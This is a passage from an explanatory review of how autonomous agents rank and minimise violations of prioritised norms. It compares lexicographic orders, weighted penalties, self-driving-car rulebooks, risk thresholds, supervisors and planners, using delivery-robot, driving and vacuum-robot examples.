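Each level applies to a single state, so the ranking can treat the same violations differently depending on when they happen. Suppose an agent could violate two unrelated, equally serious norms in one step, or violate one now and the other in the next step. These seem equally bad, but the state with two violations has a worse level, so a planner built on the ranking favours plans that spread the violations out. Gasparini and colleagues consider ranking the norms instead of the states and adding up the violations at each level, but they don't see how that version could still treat breaking a contrary-to-duty norm as worse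 than breaking the primary norm.

### Fifty robberies and one murder

Gasparini and colleagues prefer levels to penalties because of the earlier sentencing example, where adding up prison terms makes 50 robberies equal to one murder. In the later paper, they also compare levels to criminal law, which divides offences into kinds such as misdemeanours and felonies, and to security work, where leaking one document with a higher classification is supposed to be worse than leaking any number with a lower one.

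A defender of weights can reply that the number 50 comes from the length of the prison sentences, not from the addition. Someone who thinks a murder is worse than 50 robberies can give murder a weight of a million. If there is a limit to how many robberies could occur, a large enough weight gives the same ranking as strict priority.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, uses weights that guarantee this. A rule with $m$ lower-priority rules beneath it has weight $2^m$, and a car's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In the paper's example, four rules have weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a car that breaks the first and the last has an error value of 9. The weights of the $m$ rules below a rule add up to at most $2^m-1$, so together they never outweigh it. If we apply the scheme to the robot, N3 has weight 4, N1 has 2 and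 N2 has 1. The totals for T1 to T5 are 4, 2, 3, 2 and 7, which give the severity ordering again. The scheme works because the error value depends only on which rules the car broke, so no rule can count twice.

If violations can repeat without limit, enough small ones will outweigh a grave one, whatever finite weights are used. The objection to weights therefore applies here. It is hard to believe that any number of robberies could be worse than a murder, but this kind of trade-off isn't always absurd. An agency that had to leak either one secret memo or its entire archive of restricted files might well prefer to leak the memo.

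A ranking can also add penalties and still treat one murder as worse than any number of robberies. Let $n$ robberies have a total penalty of $10(1-0.9^n)$ and a murder a penalty of 20. The total for robberies then always stays below 10, half the penalty for a murder. But the first robbery adds 1 to the total and the fiftieth adds less than 0.01, so an agent that has already committed 49 has almost no reason to stop.

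Gasparini and colleagues mention that such judgements can be made without numbers by letting the designer compare sets of norms. The designer could then state that violating H1 and H5 together is worse than violating H2, although H2 is more severe than either alone. They leave open how to derive a ranking without cycles from such statements.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A severity ordering does not reflect how far a norm is violated. Censi and colleagues included the degree of violation in the *rulebook*, a format they developed for the cars of the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of prioritized rules, each with its own measure of violation. One rule can have priority over another, the two can have equal rank, or they can be incomparable. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$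 violates less than $y$.

This has the same structure as the severity ordering, but with amounts in place of a yes or no. If the priorities form a single chain, the result is the lexicographic order. If there are no priorities, $x$ has to do at least as well on every norm to rank at least as high as the alternative. Partial priorities give an ordering between these two. For example, if N3 has priority over N1 and N2, which are incomparable with each other, T2 comes first, then T3 and T4 in no particular order, then T1 and finally T5.

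Rulebooks don't treat any outcome as infeasible. Censi and colleagues point out that sometimes every option is catastrophic, and a self-driving car must still choose the least catastrophic one. They therefore measure a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid the collision will at least brake.

In one rulebook example, a car going too fast to stop can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line. It crosses the line because avoiding collisions has priority over staying in lane. In a variant, another vehicle is approaching on the other side of the line, and the rulebook has two collision rules, one for collisions that would be the car's own fault and a lower-priority one for collisions that would be somebody else's. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Taken literally, this order would have the car accept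 a fatal crash for which another driver is to blame to avoid a scratch for which it would be at fault itself.

Leaving priorities open can be useful. A car approaching an obstacle has four possible paths:

- Path *a* ends at the obstacle.
- Path *b* squeezes past within the lane, with too little clearance.
- Paths *c* and *d* leave the lane and keep their distance, and *d* is longer.

Not getting stuck has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Clearance and lane keeping are in between, with neither having priority over the other. So *c* is better than *d*, which is better than *a*. *b* is also better than *a*, but is incomparable with *c* and *d*. A regulator could let manufacturers decide how to order clearance and lane keeping. If a manufacturer puts lane keeping first, *b* is best, and if it puts clearance first, *c* is best.

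Censi and colleagues prove that three operations never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule below all the others, and merging rules of equal rank into one, which can be a weighted sum. A country could therefore extend an international rulebook without contradicting it, and could use weights within a rank but not across ranks.

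ScenicRules tests whether people agree with such rankings. Its 19 rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible priority orders, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. They compared the resulting rulebook with a dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of driving paths in 92 scenarios. The rulebook matched 80.9% of the preferences. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on such data, matched 82.3%, and the median annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. These results suggest that there is little room to improve on the hand-written rulebook.

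Choosing the order of the groups separately for each scenario raised the match to about 86%, although this figure seems to come from the same preferences used to choose the orders. In one scenario, pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard rulebook ranks swerving to keep a distance above holding course, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A single fixed order of priorities apparently doesn't capture everything people care about.

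### A car that never leaves the garage

In all these examples, the outcome of each option is known. Strict priority has much worse consequences when outcomes are uncertain. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, describes a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can drive its passenger to the destination or stay in the garage. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, strict priority makes the car stay there, however small the risk on the road and however urgent the trip.

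The delivery robot would have the same problem if N1 had priority over N3 and a second corridor had opened. It would stay at the depot if there were a one-in-a-million chance that a faulty map would lead it into the zone.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised this difficulty for moral theories with absolute prohibitions. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The ban on killing innocent people protects him if he is doing this by accident but not if he is doing it on purpose, and nobody knows which is the case.

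If a ban on killing innocent people applies whenever an act has any chance of killing one, it forbids far too much, since almost everything we do carries some such chance. If it applies only when the person's innocence is certain, it forbids almost nothing. The natural compromise is a threshold. For example, one may shoot someone if the chance that he is innocent is at most 5%.

Jackson and Smith object to thresholds with a case of two skiers, each threatening a different group of ten people. Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. That is below the threshold, so the theory allows each shooting. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is $1-0.96^2$, or about 7.8%, which is above the threshold, so the theory forbids shooting both.

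*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends the threshold on individualist grounds. The prohibition protects each person separately, so one should ask, for each skier, whether the evidence against him is good enough. The combined figure of 7.8% describes the pair, and a pair has no claim against being shot. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities more generally, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations using neglected tools from decision theory.

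The individualist reply matters for cars because they make many trips. Suppose the threshold is one chance in a million per trip. A fleet that makes a million trips at that risk has a 63% chance of at least one collision. The operator has done nothing wrong if it owes each pedestrian only a low individual risk. But if it is answerable for the total risk, somebody has to set a threshold for the whole fleet instead of for single trips.

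Engineers have arrived at thresholds too. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule $r$ a risk measure $\rho_r$ and a threshold $\gamma_r$. The planner then compares possible paths $\tau$ by how far their risk exceeds the threshold:

$$r_{risk}(\tau)=\max\{\rho_r(\tau)-\gamma_r,\ 0\}$$

All paths below the threshold count as equally good under that rule, so lower-priority rules can determine which is best. If the collision risk of driving is acceptable, the car leaves the garage because leaving better satisfies the rule about reaching the destination.

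The risk measure can be different for each rule, and the choice can determine the answer. Take a path with one chance in 10,000 of a collision that does 1,000 units of harm, and otherwise no harm:

| Risk measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average over all outcomes | 0.1 |
| Value at risk, 99% | The smallest level that harm stays within with probability at least 99% | 0 |
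| Conditional value at risk, 99% | The average over the worst 1% of outcomes | 10 |
| Worst case | The greatest possible harm | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 1, the path is acceptable by the first two measures and unacceptable by the last two. Value at risk is a dangerous choice for rare disasters because it would still be 0 even if the collision did a million units of harm.

Thresholds only partly solve the garage problem. In thick fog, every way of driving may exceed the collision threshold while staying in the garage does not, so the car stays there even if a passenger needs to get to hospital. If every option exceeds the threshold, the planner minimises the excess first, so even a tiny reduction in risk again outweighs all the lower rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) explicitly formulates the choice of a policy this way, as a lexicographic problem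 over the excess risks.

### Relaxing the priority

Neufeld and colleagues soften the priorities themselves. Each norm has a rank $w(i)$, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. A policy's score is then

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{expected reward}}{\text{highest possible reward}}+\sum_i b^{\,w(i)}c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the policy's expected compliance rate for norm $i$. The rate is 1 if the agent never violates the norm and 0 if it violates it as often as possible. The number $b$, which is at least 1, controls how strict the priorities are. At $b=1$ all the norms count equally. Neufeld and colleagues cite a result by Sherali and Soyster that a large enough $b$ gives the lexicographic optimum, but they deliberately choose a smaller one.

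For example, suppose policies A and B have equal rewards and are judged on two norms with ranks 2 and 1. A's compliance rate is 0.96 on the higher norm and 0.40 on the lower one, while B's rates are 0.95 and 0.90. A lexicographic order ranks A first because A does better on the higher norm. The score ranks A first only if $b$ exceeds 50, since A gains $0.01b^2$ on the higher norm and loses $0.50b$ on the lower one. With $b=10$, the scores without the reward are 100 for A and 104 for B, so B, the more balanced policy, ranks first. In the Pac-Man experiments, raising $b$ also improved compliance with the higher norm slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

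We can use the same arithmetic to find how much risk a given $b$ permits. Suppose avoiding collisions has rank 2, reaching the destination has rank 1, and the chance of a collision on a trip is $p$. Ignoring the reward, driving loses $b^2p$ on the higher norm and gains $b$ on the lower one, so the car drives whenever $p$ is below $1/b$. With $b=10$, the value Neufeld and colleagues used for Pac-Man, it would accept any chance of a collision below 10%. To limit the chance to one in a million, $b$ would have to be a million.

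$b$ sets how much more a norm counts than one a rank below it, and the same value applies to every pair of neighbouring ranks. A million may be right for collisions against punctuality but far too high for punctuality against comfort. The designers can avoid this problem by leaving gaps between the ranks. With $b=10$ and ranks of 7, 1 and 0, collisions count a million times as much as punctuality, and punctuality ten times as much as comfort. But the designers are then choosing each weight separately and using the ranks only to record their choices.

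The method can reproduce two of the rankings in the first table. If we give N3, N1 and N2 the ranks 3, 2 and 1 and multiply the plain counts by $b^{\,w(i)}$, then $b=2$ gives T1 to T5 penalties of 8, 4, 6, 12 and 14, the same order as the weights 2, 1 and 5. Any $b$ above 3 gives the lexicographic order. Using compliance rates instead of plain counts means dividing by the largest possible number of violations, so one step in the zone would count about half as much if an errand could last twice as long.

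### One norm or two?

Adding up violations assumes that the list of norms divides wrongdoing into sensible units. Suppose the hospital's safety and hygiene manuals both ban the robot from the zone, and somebody lists both bans. What the robot may do hasn't changed, but each step it takes in the zone now counts as two violations.

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total count, one ban | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
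| Total count, two bans | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, one ban | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Weighted sum, two bans | 5 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

Under the total count, T1 no longer ties with T2, and staying at the depot becomes the single best option. Under the weighted sum, T4 drops below T5, so the robot would do better to trespass silently and come back without delivering than to deliver after three steps in the zone with its horn on. The designers can fix the weighted sum by splitting the weight of 2 between the two bans. The total count has no weights to split, so they would have to notice the duplicate and delete it.

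Inclusion, the severity ordering and the lexicographic order all give norms priority without adding them up. Listing the same ban twice doesn't change their results, as long as the copies are next to each other in the lexicographic order's list. The power-of-two weights in ScenicRules also adjust for the duplicate. N3's weight rises from 4 to 8 because it now has three norms below it.

Inclusion has the opposite weakness. If the hospital merges N1 and N3 into a single norm, "deliver without entering the zone", the robot violates it in all five traces. T1, T2 and T4 then rank equally, and so do T3 and T5, although the robot delivers in only one of those two.

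Duplicate norms are easy to find because the robot violates them in exactly the same traces. Overlapping norms are harder to deal with. A ban on entering the zone and a ban on carrying infection out of it partly protect the same thing, and how much breaking both should count depends on why the hospital has them.

The wording of a rule also affects the ranking in practice. Chang and colleagues tested alternative versions of some of their driving rules on the human preference data. When they checked only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, rather than its whole body, the rulebook's preferred path changed in 69 pairs and its agreement with people fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Adding up every moment when the car was too close to other vehicles, instead of taking the worst one, changed the preferred path in only six pairs.

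## How does an agent choose the least-violating action or plan?

The rankings so far compare finished traces. A robot at the depot has to choose among a few next actions before any trace is finished, and each action may lead to many traces. Judging those actions one step at a time takes the least computation.

### Filtering the next action

The normative supervisor, which kept the pacifist merchant out of unnecessary danger in the earlier example, works this way. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It works alongside an agent that has already learned its job and has an estimate, for each action in each state, of the total reward that will follow. Left alone, the agent would take the action with the highest estimate. The supervisor shortens the list first:

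1. It turns the labels of the present state into facts, and the norms into rules of a defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover works out which obligations and prohibitions are in force.
3. If some action is obligatory, the supervisor returns only that action. Otherwise it removes the forbidden actions and returns the rest.
4. If nothing remains, it counts how many of the rules in force directly conflict with each action, and returns the actions with the lowest count. The algorithm for this step has the name LesserEvil.

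The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated reward from the list it gets back, so norms have strict priority over reward. Because the norms are separate from what the agent has learned, the hospital could change a rule without retraining the robot. The aims of a 2022 follow-up paper by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues include handling changing values, apparent contradictions between requirements, and situations where compliance is impossible.

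The original supervisor recognised a violation only if the prover could show that an action was forbidden. This can create a false conflict when there are two ways to fulfil one duty. Suppose the merchant must negotiate with bandits, either by handing over its goods or by singing. The original encoding turns this into a duty to hand over the goods and a duty to sing. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each duty forbids the other action. A later version of the supervisor adds each action to the facts in turn and counts the obligations that the prover can derive but cannot show to be fulfilled. Either action then fulfils the duty to negotiate. If there is also a ban on being in danger, every action in a dangerous area has at least one violation, but fighting has two, so the merchant still negotiates.

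A supervisor that filters actions one step at a time can make the delivery robot miss its deadline. At the depot, N1 forbids entering the zone, so the supervisor removes "enter the zone" from the list at every step. Nothing forbids waiting, because N3 only requires a delivery before the end of the errand and the supervisor's logic cannot reason about time. The robot waits until the deadline passes and produces T1.

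The designers could replace N3 with a rule that the robot must move towards the clinic whenever it is carrying medicine. Waiting and entering would then each conflict with one rule. LesserEvil gives every rule the same weight, so the robot's reward would break the tie. The logic lets designers rank rules, but the ranking applies only where one rule requires something that another forbids, so it can't settle a conflict that exists only because of the map.

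In Pac-Man tests with a ban on eating ghosts, the remaining violations all happened in states where every available action broke a norm. The supervisor picks the least bad action in those states, but it does nothing earlier to keep the agent out of them.

### Swapping one step of a plan

An agent can also start with a complete plan and check each step just before taking it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims. The vehicle must reach each victim within 45 units of time. A user assigns it one of the victims. Some cells are hazard zones, which the vehicle can enter but shouldn't.

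The "deontic" agent compares the result of its next planned step with the results of the other steps it could take. If another step leads to a normatively better state, here one outside a hazard zone, the agent takes that step and keeps the rest of its plan unchanged. As the rule is written, an agent that moves north instead of east would make its remaining moves from the wrong cell, unless something else corrected its course.

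Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran this agent and four others on 1,000 random maps. When a hazard cell took six units of time to enter instead of one, avoiding hazards saved time, and the deontic agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.3% of runs, compared with 72.6% for an agent that ignored the hazards. When hazard cells took no extra time, the deontic agent's rate was 81.1% and the other agent's was 100%, so the ban prevented almost one assigned rescue in five. Detours that outlast the deadline and victims inside hazard zones could both explain the losses. The deontic agent never weighs entering a hazard zone against leaving somebody to die, which would be acceptable if the zone could kill the rescuers but hard to accept if it could only cause cosmetic damage.

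The "utilitarian" agent in the same experiment is short-sighted in a different way. It can divert to pick up another victim within five cells if this raises its utility, which includes 50 points for each victim on board and minus 100 for each death. But it compares its current utility only with its utility just after the pick-up. The 50 points usually outweigh the utility lost on the trip, and the comparison leaves out the assigned victim's death, which the diversion may cause later. With no time penalty for hazards, this agent rescued its assigned victim in only 63.3% of runs.

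Two other agents avoid hazards and pick up extra victims. One ignores how the extra rescues affect its assignment. It completed the assignment in 50.7% of runs and rescued 1.361 victims on average. The "dutiful" agent first checks whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time. It completed 81.1% of its assignments and rescued 1.540 victims on average. Looking ahead seems to improve both completion and rescues, but the dutiful agent was also limited to one extra rescue per mission, so looking ahead wasn't the only difference between the two.

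### A door that locks behind you

Suppose the delivery robot is on another floor, at a junction. It can cross a narrow part of the restricted zone in one step and deliver. It can also take a side corridor outside the zone, but the door locks behind it, and the corridor ends at a wide part of the zone that takes three steps to cross. The robot always sounds its horn in the zone. With the weights from before, each step in the zone costs 2 and a missed delivery costs 5:

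```
junction
├── cross here (2) ── deliver (0)                        total 2
└── side corridor (0)
    ├── cross in three steps (2+2+2) ── deliver (0)      total 6
    └── wait (0) ── miss the deadline (5)                total 5
```

A robot that minimises the violation in its next step takes the corridor, because that step has a violation of 0 and the alternative has 2. At the far end it waits, for the same reason, and misses the deadline. Each choice minimised the immediate violation, but the robot ends with a total violation of 5 when it could have had 2.

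To avoid this, the robot can work backwards from the ends of the branches. At the far end of the corridor the best total is 5, so taking the corridor costs 0 + 5, and crossing at the junction costs 2. If actions have uncertain results, each branch counts in proportion to its probability:

$$C(s)=\min_{a}\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}Pr(s,a,s')\,C(s')\Big]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the violations in this step, and $C(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ onwards. Suppose a second door at the end of the corridor leads straight to the clinic and is open with probability $q$. The corridor then has an expected cost of $5(1-q)$, which is below 2 if $q$ is above 0.6.

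### Adding the norms to the model

The costs in the tree are easy to assign because each step in the zone is a violation by itself. When a norm covers several steps, the planner has to keep track of what has already happened, so Kasenberg and Scheutz combine the MDP with one automaton per norm, as described earlier.

At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it for that step. Suspending a norm adds a cost equal to its weight, as in the calculation of the deletion cost. The planner looks for a policy that lets every automaton accept at the lowest expected total cost. A cost that arises $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, because otherwise the total could be infinite for an agent that never stops.

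Since these agents run forever, "accept" concerns what happens in the long run. Planning therefore has three stages:

1. Find the parts of the combined model where the agent can stay forever while all the automata accept.
2. Within each part, calculate the lowest expected cost of staying there.
3. Use those costs to work backwards through the rest of the model, as in the tree. States from which the agent can't reach any such part keep the maximum possible cost.

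In the second stage, the least-violating behaviour might skip a state that the agent must visit again and again for an automaton to accept. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest taking occasional random actions so that the agent visits every state. In practice, they had better results by limiting the agent to its least-violating actions and then repeating the first stage, which was enough in every domain they tested.

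The wording of a task has a large effect on this planner, because suspending a norm in some steps can't make up for a missing delivery. If the norm is "eventually deliver", the planner would send the robot through any number of steps in the zone to make the delivery, whatever the weights. On a map with no route to the clinic, no policy would let the automaton accept, so every state would keep the maximum penalty and the planner could not rank the policies. N3 refers to a labelled deadline, so the robot can suspend the norm in the deadline step, incur a penalty of 5 and continue.

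The main practical limit is the size of the planning problem. With three norms, each ordinary action has eight versions, one for every combination of norms kept and suspended, and with twenty norms it has more than a million. Each automaton also multiplies the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms. The method also requires the agent to know the probability of every result of every action.

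### Reconsidering the past

Once the agent is running, it can revise its earlier decisions about keeping and suspending norms. For example, the rule that the robot must not enter the kitchen after being in the isolation ward has a weight of 1. The robot spent one step in the ward and kept the rule in force, since it had no reason to expect a trip to the kitchen. Someone then sends it to the kitchen for three steps. If its earlier decision stands, it has to suspend the rule three times, for a total weight of 3, but if it treats the rule as suspended during the step in the ward, the total is 1.

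The agent therefore keeps a list of the combined states it could be in, given what has happened and every way it could have kept or suspended the norms. For each state, it stores the lowest total violation that could have led there. At every step, it picks the state with the lowest sum of past and expected future violation, and acts from there.

This gives the reading of the whole trace with the lowest penalty. But once the robot has taken the penalty for its step in the ward, further steps in the kitchen add no penalty, so it has no reason to leave quickly. That is the wrong behaviour if the rule exists to prevent infection.

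The planner doesn't have this hindsight, because its definitions, taken literally, make the agent choose between keeping and suspending a norm before it sees where its action leads. Suppose a lift delivers the robot into the zone one time in ten by mistake. The expected cost should be a tenth of N1's weight, or 0.2. But if the robot keeps N1 and lands in the zone, it reaches a state from which N1's automaton can never accept, and the planner assigns that state the maximum cost. Suspending N1 on every ride therefore has a lower expected cost, so the planner does that and counts the full 2, ten times what it should. Reconsidering the past can correct the recorded cost after a ride, but the overestimate may lead the robot to take the stairs instead.

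### A puddle, broken glass and a phone call

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that works in two rooms, one of which contains a person. The robot has up to four norms: it should keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and not let people get injured (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99.

In the simplest scenario, the robot's only task is to keep the rooms clean, which is impossible because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot cleans for as long as it can, then recharges, because a short break is a smaller violation than letting the battery run out and leaving the rooms permanently dirty.

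Next, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs $1+0.99+0.99^2\approx 2.97$ and vacuuming costs 200, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if that room is messy.

With broken glass on the floor, waiting is no longer safe, because the person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step and will get hurt on entering. Kasenberg and Scheutz put the cost of ignoring the glass for one step at $1+0.125\times40{,}000=5{,}001$. The robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage because that has a lower cost of 200.

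In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and will still be talking with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives. After the warning, the robot can leave the glass where it is forever:

$$5\times0.99\times0.8+\frac{1}{1-0.99}=103.96$$

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up.

The 100 in that sum comes entirely from the discount factor. Without discounting, glass that stays on the floor forever would add an infinite amount to the sum. With a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, it adds 200, and the total rises to about 204. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though the norms and their weights are the same. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether later violations should count for less. They mention the average violation per step as an alternative, but temporary violations don't affect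 that average, so a robot could break any norm for the first thousand steps.

### Giving reasons for a violation

If rules have only weights, many minor violations, such as leaving floors dirty, can together outweigh an injury. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule a priority as well as a weight. The planner trades off rules of the same priority by their weights, but no amount of compliance with lower-priority rules can justify breaking a higher-priority one. This produces a lexicographic order in which each level is a weighted sum. Designers can also make the penalty for breaking a rule depend on how many objects are involved.

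Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, though it could walk out without paying:

| What the robot does | Items stolen | Wanted items missing |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and steals the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The ban on stealing has the higher priority, so the robot buys one item. If the two rules had the same priority and equal weights, buying one item and stealing the other would tie with buying only one.

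Because the robot has explicit rules, it can explain which ones it broke and why. When someone asks why it did something, it checks whether it did so, and then whether it could have done otherwise. If it could, it constructs an alternative trace and compares the violations. When asked why it didn't bring everything, the robot answers that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If asked, it describes the alternative and names the item it would have stolen. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says that buying the watch would have been just as good.

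The delivery robot could defend T2 in the same way, by saying that it had to enter the zone to deliver. T4 would be harder to defend, since anyone could ask why the robot didn't leave the zone after one step.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed dialogues to 89 people online. Some dialogues contained the full explanations, some gave vague answers such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and some used clumsy literal translations of the formulas. People rated the full explanations as more intelligible than either alternative, and more often agreed that they understood how the robot made decisions. They also trusted the robot's ability to follow norms more when it gave full explanations than when it gave literal translations. The difference in trust between full and vague explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

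The study measured how well people felt they understood the robot but did not test whether they could predict what it would do next. The system also assumes a deterministic world and a robot that has already found the best plan, so it cannot give an answer when the robot made a mistake or was unlucky, which is when people are most likely to want one.

### Planning for a team

In the harbour example, a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat have to divide up the work, and none of them can see everything. The usual model for such a problem is a decentralised partially observable MDP, in which each agent acts on its own observations but all of them share one reward. Gasparini and colleagues adapted this model to their severity ordering. In place of a single number, the reward depends on the severity levels, and their planner improves the team's policies by solving a sequence of linear programs.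 (A linear program finds the best value of a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums.)

A sequence of such programs can enforce strict priority without large weights. The first program minimises how much the team can expect to be at the worst level. The second does the same for the next level, under the constraint that the result for the worst level must not get worse, and so on down the list. In Gasparini and colleagues' experiments, the planner found policies as good as those of existing methods and ran significantly faster.

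But strict priorities bring back the garage problem. The team would leave the area unmonitored just to lower, from 5% to 4.9%, the chance of letting an unauthorised boat through. Risk thresholds like those in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks avoid this if both figures are below the threshold.

### When the agent doesn't know the facts

Expected cost requires probabilities, and an agent may not have any. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* handles a single decision by an agent that only has beliefs, some of which may leave a question open. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) Each norm has a weight, and the logic defines two ways to add up the weights of the norms that a decision breaks:

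- The objective count uses the actual facts.
- The subjective count uses every situation that is compatible with the agent's beliefs, and takes the highest total among them.

Suppose a self-driving car has an emergency vehicle behind it. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car has detected the emergency vehicle but can't determine whether there is a cyclist.

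| Decision | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case | Expected, if the chance of a cyclist is $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 | $2q$ |
| Stay in position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there is in fact no cyclist. Moving right is then best by the objective count, since it causes no violations. Staying in position is still best by the subjective count, because it causes one violation in the worst case, compared with two for moving right. A car that uses the subjective count will block the emergency vehicle unnecessarily, though it couldn't have known there was no cyclist.

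Only someone judging the car afterwards can use the objective count, so the car has to choose between minimising the worst-case violation and minimising the expected violation. Minimising the expected violation means moving right whenever the chance of a cyclist is below one half. At a chance of 1%, moving right has an expected violation of 0.02, compared with 1 for staying, but minimising the worst case still means staying.

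A threshold of one half is alarmingly high for the risk of hitting a cyclist, but it results from the chosen weights. If the norm protecting cyclists had a weight of 1,000, the car would move right only if the chance of a cyclist was below one in a thousand. The worst-case rule gives the same answer for weights of 2 and 1,000. It uses only the order of the violations, so it is much less sensitive to badly chosen weights. The order is also enough to settle the earlier case of the robot with the faulty horn. The worst result of restarting the horn is T5, and the certain result of crossing at once is T3, which is better, so the robot should cross at once, whatever the size of the difference.

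The drawback of this robustness is that very unlikely possibilities count as much as likely ones. At the junction with the side corridor, a worst-case robot would cross the zone even if the second door were open 99% of the time, when the corridor's expected cost would be only 0.05, against 2 for crossing. A car whose cameras can never completely rule out a cyclist would never make way for an ambulance. Its designers would have to decide how small a chance counts as "ruled out", which brings back the problems with thresholds that Jackson and Smith raised about the two skiers. The worst-case rule also does not protect against confident mistakes. If the car wrongly believes that there is no cyclist, the subjective count for moving right is 0.

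The paper on the doxastic logic rejects averaging because the situations that an agent considers possible need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to weight them equally, but an agent can still weight them by estimated probability where it has estimates, and a car with a cyclist detector has at least a rough one. Where estimates are poor but the stakes are high, an intermediate measure such as conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, may be a better choice than either the average over all outcomes or the single worst outcome.

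### Norms about what the agent believes

The objective and subjective counts always agree if the norms refer to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. The designers could rewrite the driving norms as follows:

- Move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and you don't consider a cyclist possible.
- Don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist.

A car that is unsure about the cyclist now violates nothing by staying in position, whichever count we use. The norms also no longer conflict, since their conditions can't both be true.

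But the emergency vehicle is still stuck. The new wording changed what counts as a violation without improving anyone's situation. It also lets the car easily avoid its duty to make way by never checking for cyclists, because then it can never rule them out. The designers could add a norm that the car must check its right side when it hears a siren. They would have to write it as a duty to act, since the logic cannot express a duty to have a particular belief.

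For norms of this kind, standard software for a problem called weighted partial MaxSAT can find the best decision. The problem has hard constraints, which the solution must satisfy, and soft constraints, each with a penalty for breaking it. For the delivery robot, the map imposes the hard constraint that delivering requires entering the zone. The three norms are soft constraints, with penalties of 2 for entering, 1 for entering silently and 5 for not delivering. The solution with the lowest total penalty, 2, is to enter with the horn on and deliver. Translating the norms into this format takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting problem can still be hard, and tests on realistic problems remain future work. Because a single yes-or-no variable represents entering the zone, the solution fits both T2 and T4. To make the robot leave after one step, the designers would need a separate variable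 for each step.

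## Can agents learn to keep violations low?

Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, an agent that uses reinforcement learning does not need a model of its world. It tries actions, collects rewards and penalties, and gradually favours the actions that have led to the highest total. Q-learning, a common version, stores an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state and updates that estimate after every step.

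### A penalty for each breach

De Giacomo and others introduced the restraining bolt in 2019 and named it after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. Their bolt rewarded an agent for making temporal formulas true. The *normative* restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises violations instead. It follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations in terms of the sanction for failing to fulfil them. The designer chooses a penalty for each norm, and the agent loses that many points whenever the norm's resetting automaton records a violation.

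With the earlier weights as penalties, the delivery robot loses 2 points for each of its three steps in the restricted zone in T4. Without the reset, the automaton would stay in its accepting state and the robot would keep losing 2 points per step even after leaving the zone, so it would have no reason to leave.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolt on the pacifist merchant, with a penalty of 5 for being in danger and 120 for not handing over its goods when attacked. After 5,000 training games, the merchant gave up its goods in the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and bypassed the second. Neither of the single formulas for full and weak compliance had produced this behaviour. But the team had set up the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market and couldn't stay at home, its equivalent of T1.

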